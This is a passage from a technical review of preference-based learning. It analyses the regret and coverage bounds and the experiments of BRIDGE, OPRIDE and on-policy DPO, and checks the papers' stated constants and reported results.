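The constants in the radius are large. The smallest test problem in the paper has five states, four actions, eight steps and two demonstrations. For $\delta = 0.05$ we get a radius of about 145, even without the term that contains $p_{\min}$. A Hellinger distance never exceeds 1, so this set excludes no policies. The radius falls below 1 only after about 108,000 demonstrations. The formula also depends on $p_{\min}$, a property of the expert that the learner doesn't know.

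### Comparisons inside the set

In each of $T$ rounds, BRIDGE selects two policies, generates a trajectory from each and receives a label indicating which is better. The labels follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is linear in known features of the trajectory, $w^{\star\top}\phi(\tau)$, with $\lVert\phi(\tau)\rVert\le B$ and $\lVert w^\star\rVert\le W$. BRIDGE estimates $w^\star$ from the labels so far and discards every policy in $\hat\Pi$ that another member beats by more than the remaining uncertainty. It then picks the pair of surviving policies for which the estimated preferences and transitions are most uncertain.

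Regret here counts the average shortfall of the two chosen policies in each round. The theory takes the expert to be the best policy, so the set is safe only if the demonstrations are optimal for the labeller's preferences. Up to constants and further logarithms, the bound on regret is

$$\sqrt{T\log\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,p_{\min}}}.$$

The size of the set limits how much the expected features of its members can differ. Any two members are within $2b_n$ of each other, so their expected features differ by at most $4\sqrt2\,B\,b_n$. Smaller differences reduce the total uncertainty over the $T$ rounds, which produces the factor $\log(1+T/n)$. The paper gives the bound on the differences as $4\sqrt2\,B/\sqrt n$, with $1/\sqrt n$ in place of the radius $b_n$. By our calculation, this omits a factor of more than 200 in the five-state example.

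Macuglia and colleagues emphasise that regret vanishes as $n$ grows with $T$ fixed. Confining the learner to the set is enough to guarantee this. Every member's reward is within $4\sqrt2\,WB\,b_n$ of the expert's (apart from the error in $\hat P$), so a learner that ignored all the labels would also have regret of order $T/\sqrt n$. When $n$ is much larger than $T$, the first term of the theorem's bound is also of order $T/\sqrt n$. The comparisons improve the rate when there are more rounds than demonstrations. For example, with $T = 10{,}000$, $n = 100$ and all constants set to 1, the first term is 215 and $T/\sqrt n$ is 1,000.

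### What BRIDGE computes in practice

The experiments used two small discrete problems and two simulated robots, Reacher (an arm) and Ant (a four-legged walker), with between 2 and 30 demonstrations. The simulated labeller preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. In all four environments, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than behavioral cloning and an online preference method that used no demonstrations. The figures average 20 runs according to their captions, but the appendix gives 30 for the discrete problems.

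Computing the set requires measuring each candidate policy's distance from the clone. Summing over all trajectories would be impractical, but for deterministic policies the distance can be computed recursively over time steps, because its square equals the probability of reaching, within one episode, a state where the two policies act differently. Listing the candidates is harder. The five-state problem has 1,024 deterministic policies, and the program checked them all. For a four-by-four grid, it drew 500,000 random policies and kept fewer than 50. The online baseline then searched those policies plus enough random ones to make 1,000, so its starting pool depended on BRIDGE's filter.

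For the robots, the candidates were copies of the clone with small or large random changes to their parameters. The program kept those close to the clone, measuring closeness by average features instead of Hellinger distance. It assumed the transitions were known, and it compared the policy that currently looked best with a random member of the set. The radius was a tuning parameter. With a large radius, BRIDGE performed like the online baseline, and with a very small one, it permanently excluded the good policies.

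A separate test on the grid measured what fraction of the candidates passed the filter. In the noisy data, random actions replaced some of the expert's actions.

| Demonstrations | No noise | 10% random actions | 20% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

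Adding demonstrations shrinks the set if the demonstrations are clean, but barely shrinks it if a fifth of their actions are random. The published formula cannot have produced these percentages, because it gives a radius far above 1 even for 1,000 demonstrations. The main experiment on the grid also used ten demonstrations, but its filter removed nearly every candidate, so the two experiments must have used different radii or different pools of candidates.

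### Querying where possible optima disagree

BRIDGE narrows the set of policies with demonstrations, whereas *OPRIDE* narrows it with comparisons. OPRIDE's learner has $N$ unlabelled trajectories and can request only $K$ comparisons, so each query should provide as much information as possible about the best policy.

In the procedure that the paper analyses, the learner fits a reward function $\hat R$ after each comparison and keeps every function that agrees with it closely on the pairs so far:

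$$\hat{\mathcal R}_k=\Big\{R\in\mathcal R:\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big([R(\tau_i^1)-R(\tau_i^2)]-[\hat R(\tau_i^1)-\hat R(\tau_i^2)]\big)^2\le\beta_k\Big\}.$$

For each remaining reward function, Bellman-consistent pessimism finds the best policy the offline data can support. These policies form the set $\Pi_k$, and each might be optimal. The learner then chooses two policies in $\Pi_k$ and two reward functions in $\hat{\mathcal R}_k$ that disagree as much as possible about the difference in value between the policies. It runs both policies and asks for a comparison of the resulting trajectories.

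This works because every policy in $\Pi_k$ is optimal for some reward function in the set. Suppose one of these policies falls short of the policy chosen under the true reward by $g$. The reward function it is optimal for gives it at least as high a value as the other policy, so that function and the true reward differ by at least $g$ on the gap in value between the two policies. If the largest such difference is small, every policy in $\Pi_k$ is nearly as good as the data allow. If it is large, the algorithm queries the pair where it occurs, because a label there can rule out the most.

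Querying wherever reward functions disagree would be less efficient. Suppose two actions end the episode with an unknown reward between $-1$ and 1, and two others have a known reward of zero but lead to a state with value 5. The reward functions disagree most about the first two actions, but no optimal policy takes either of them, so no policy in $\Pi_k$ does.

The analysed algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it has queried. Up to a constant, its expected shortfall is at most

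$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\log(N|\mathcal Q||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,d_E\log(K|\mathcal R|)}{K(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The first term is the error from the finite offline dataset, where $C^\dagger$ is the dataset's concentrability coefficient, $\mathcal Q$ is the class of value functions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The second term is the error from the limited number of comparisons. The Eluder dimension $d_E$ is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each one can provide information that the earlier ones did not.

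Two details need correcting. The theorem sets $\beta_k$ to a value that shrinks as $K$ grows, but the sum in $\hat{\mathcal R}_k$ does not shrink, so the set could exclude the true reward function. The proof requires a threshold proportional to $\log(K|\mathcal R|/\delta)$, which a lemma in the appendix uses. We also find that inverting the sigmoid increases the bound on squared error by a factor of $\kappa^2$, so $\kappa$ belongs outside the square root.

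### OPRIDE as implemented

The program that produced the results has neither $\hat{\mathcal R}_k$ nor $\Pi_k$. It trains several reward networks on resampled comparisons and a value function for each. It then searches the stored trajectories for the pair on which two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$ disagree most:

$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|.$$

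It never runs a policy to generate a query. After the last comparison, it trains one policy on the stored data, using a lower discount factor where the value estimates vary widely. A variant of the theorem covers queries drawn from stored trajectories. This variant adds a term for how well the data cover the states the best policy visits, but the paper omits the proof of that term. The variant still assumes the two sets and returns a mixture.

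With ten comparisons per task, the implemented method averaged 67.3 on ten simulated manipulation tasks (our average of the individual scores; the paper reports 65.3). The strongest baseline, which selects queries by information gain, averaged 57.0. A more informative test changed only how the program chose its queries and kept the final training step fixed. Over seven tasks, random queries averaged 58.1, queries chosen by disagreement between reward networks 56.8, and queries chosen by disagreement between value functions 83.5. Most of the gain came from two tasks. On one of them, inserting a peg, the three methods scored 13.8, 9.7 and 79.0. These results support using value functions to choose queries, but they don't test the effect of restricting the queries to $\Pi_k$.

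High scores don't always mean that the comparisons were informative. On a pushing task, the same offline algorithm scored 57.5 when every reward was zero and 59.1 with *OPRIDE*'s queries. The difference was much larger on a sweeping task, where it scored 29.0 with zero rewards and 78.5 with the queries.

### A region that on-policy DPO enters

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses batched on-policy learning with the DPO loss, without an explicit set of policies. Each round trains only on $n$ new comparisons between the current policy's responses. Unlike in Direct Nash Optimization, the reference policy remains the initial policy $\pi_0$, so the target is the same in every round.

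The theory covers policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$, with $d$ features, $\lVert\phi\rVert\le1$ and $\lVert\theta\rVert\le R$. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the target $\pi^\star$ has parameters $\theta^\star$ in this class. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features under a policy's responses, averaged over prompts. The coverage of the target by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ with

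$$u^\top V(\pi^\star)\,u\le C\,u^\top V(\pi)\,u\quad\text{for every direction }u.$$

Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage among policies whose parameters lie within $r$ of $\theta^\star$. It is at most $e^{2r}$, because a small change in the parameters can change the probabilities only by a limited factor.

If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the target, then with high probability the next one is within $r_{k+1}$, where

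$$r_{k+1}^2=\xi\,C(r_k),\qquad \xi=\frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\beta^2 n}\log\frac{9\beta RKn}{\delta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $V(\pi^\star)$ and $K$ is the number of rounds. The proof bounds the error in preference probabilities with the square-root likelihood argument, inverts the sigmoid, and uses coverage to turn the bound on the sampled responses into a bound on the parameters' error. A better policy therefore samples more informative responses for the next round.

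The batch has to be large enough to start this process. For a chosen factor $\eta<1$, the proof requires

$$\xi\le\min\left\{\frac{\eta^2R^2}{C(R)},\;\frac{1}{4\beta^2C(R)},\;\frac{\eta^2}{e^2}\right\},$$

so $n$ must grow in proportion to $C(R)$, the coverage at the start. It also requires that $\sqrt{C(r)}$ be convex, or that a convex bound such as $e^r$ replace it. After $K$ rounds,

$$\lVert\theta_K-\theta^\star\rVert^2\le\max\left\{\frac{e^2\xi}{\eta^2},\;R^2\eta^{2K}\right\},$$

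and the same quantity bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi_K$ and $\pi^\star$ in both directions. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The first depends on the batch size but no longer on $C(R)$, because near the target the coverage is close to 1.

For example, take $R=3$, $\beta=\frac13$, $\eta=\frac12$ and the worst-case coverage $C(r)=e^{2r}$. The largest permitted $\xi$ is 0.0056, and the bounds develop as follows.

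| Round | Bound on distance to target | Bound on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| start | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 1.18 |

If all comparisons came from the initial policy, the factor of 403 would remain. Reducing the same bound to 0.083 would take about 327 batches' worth of comparisons, while the on-policy learner used four. With batches a quarter of the size, however, the on-policy learner's bound would still be 3 after the first round and after every later round.

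With ten features and the best possible $\lambda$ of 0.1, we calculate that each round needs about 14 billion comparisons, again because of the constants. The result is more useful for its rates. When $\beta$ is about $1/R$, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ on-policy takes on the order of $\max\{R^2/\epsilon^2,\;C(R)\log(R/\epsilon)\}$ comparisons in total. The paper's lower bound for purely offline methods is of order $C(R)/\epsilon^2$, on problems where the initial policy is very uneven and the target is nearly uniform.

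This advantage comes from better sampling, which a well-chosen fixed distribution can also provide. If half of the comparisons come from a distribution designed to represent all feature directions, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons doesn't depend on $C(R)$. Computing the design requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

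In the experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, while three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%. On-policy training also did much better on TL;DR summaries over five rounds, while training on the first batch alone stopped improving early and then got worse. But only the on-policy runs received new labels in every round. A comparison with a fixed dataset of the same total size, sampled from the initial policy, would have separated the effect of better coverage from that of more data.

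### Whether a smaller set improves coverage

Shrinking the set does not improve coverage while the distributions stay fixed, even though the two changes occur together in the table of rounds. The following derivation of this result is our own.

For the policies above, the error in the log-ratio of two responses is linear in the parameters. Write $\theta=\theta^\star+su$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $s$ is the distance from the target. Then

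$$D_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)=-s\,u^\top\big[\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big].$$

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of pairs in the data, $\nu$ the distribution on which we want a small error, and $M_\mu$ and $M_\nu$ the averages of $[\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)][\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)]^\top$ under each. The quotient of squared errors is

$$\frac{\mathbb E_\nu[D_\theta^2]}{\mathbb E_\mu[D_\theta^2]}=\frac{s^2\,u^\top M_\nu u}{s^2\,u^\top M_\mu u}=\frac{u^\top M_\nu u}{u^\top M_\mu u}.$$

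The distance $s$ cancels, so with $\mu$ and $\nu$ fixed, the concentrability coefficient is the same for a ball of radius 3 around the target as for a ball of radius 0.001. The errors shrink with the radius, by the same factor under both distributions.

The coefficient falls only if the distributions change. Suppose the target assigns three responses probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the fixed data come from a policy that assigns them (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). The learned policy's log-weight for the third response is too high by $s$. As in Direct Nash Optimization, we measure the error on pairs with one response from the target and one from the learned policy.

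| Error $s$ | Quotient, both distributions fixed | Quotient, fixed data | Quotient, data from the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 1.01 |

In the first column of quotients, both responses come from the target. With fixed data, the quotient here gets slightly worse as the learned policy approaches the target. With data from the learned policy, the quotient approaches 1, because both responses then come from a distribution close to the target's. If fixed data never contain the third response, the quotient is infinite however small $s$ is.

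The same cancellation occurs for value functions. If $f=Q^\pi+sg$, the Bellman error of $f$ is $s$ times a function that doesn't depend on $s$, because the operator $\mathcal T^\pi$ is affine. Tightening the version space of value functions therefore doesn't change the coefficient of a given policy, provided that the class contains the functions $f$ with smaller $s$.

A set can lower the coefficient with fixed distributions if it excludes whole directions of error. A class of policies with fewer features does this, and removing the worst policies from a finite class can too. A threshold on the preference loss doesn't, because the policies close enough to the target remain in the set, in every direction the class allows. Early stopping doesn't either, if the target lies well inside the region it permits. For neural networks, the errors are only approximately linear near the target, so the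 cancellation is also approximate.

A smaller feasible solution space in Direct Nash Optimization would thus improve coverage mainly by keeping the sampling policies closer to the targets. In BRIDGE, the bound on $C$ approaches 1 with more demonstrations because the clone's probabilities of visiting the expert's states get closer to the expert's own. In the main theorem of *OPRIDE*, $C^\dagger$ is a property of a fixed dataset, so comparisons cannot lower it, however many reward functions they rule out.
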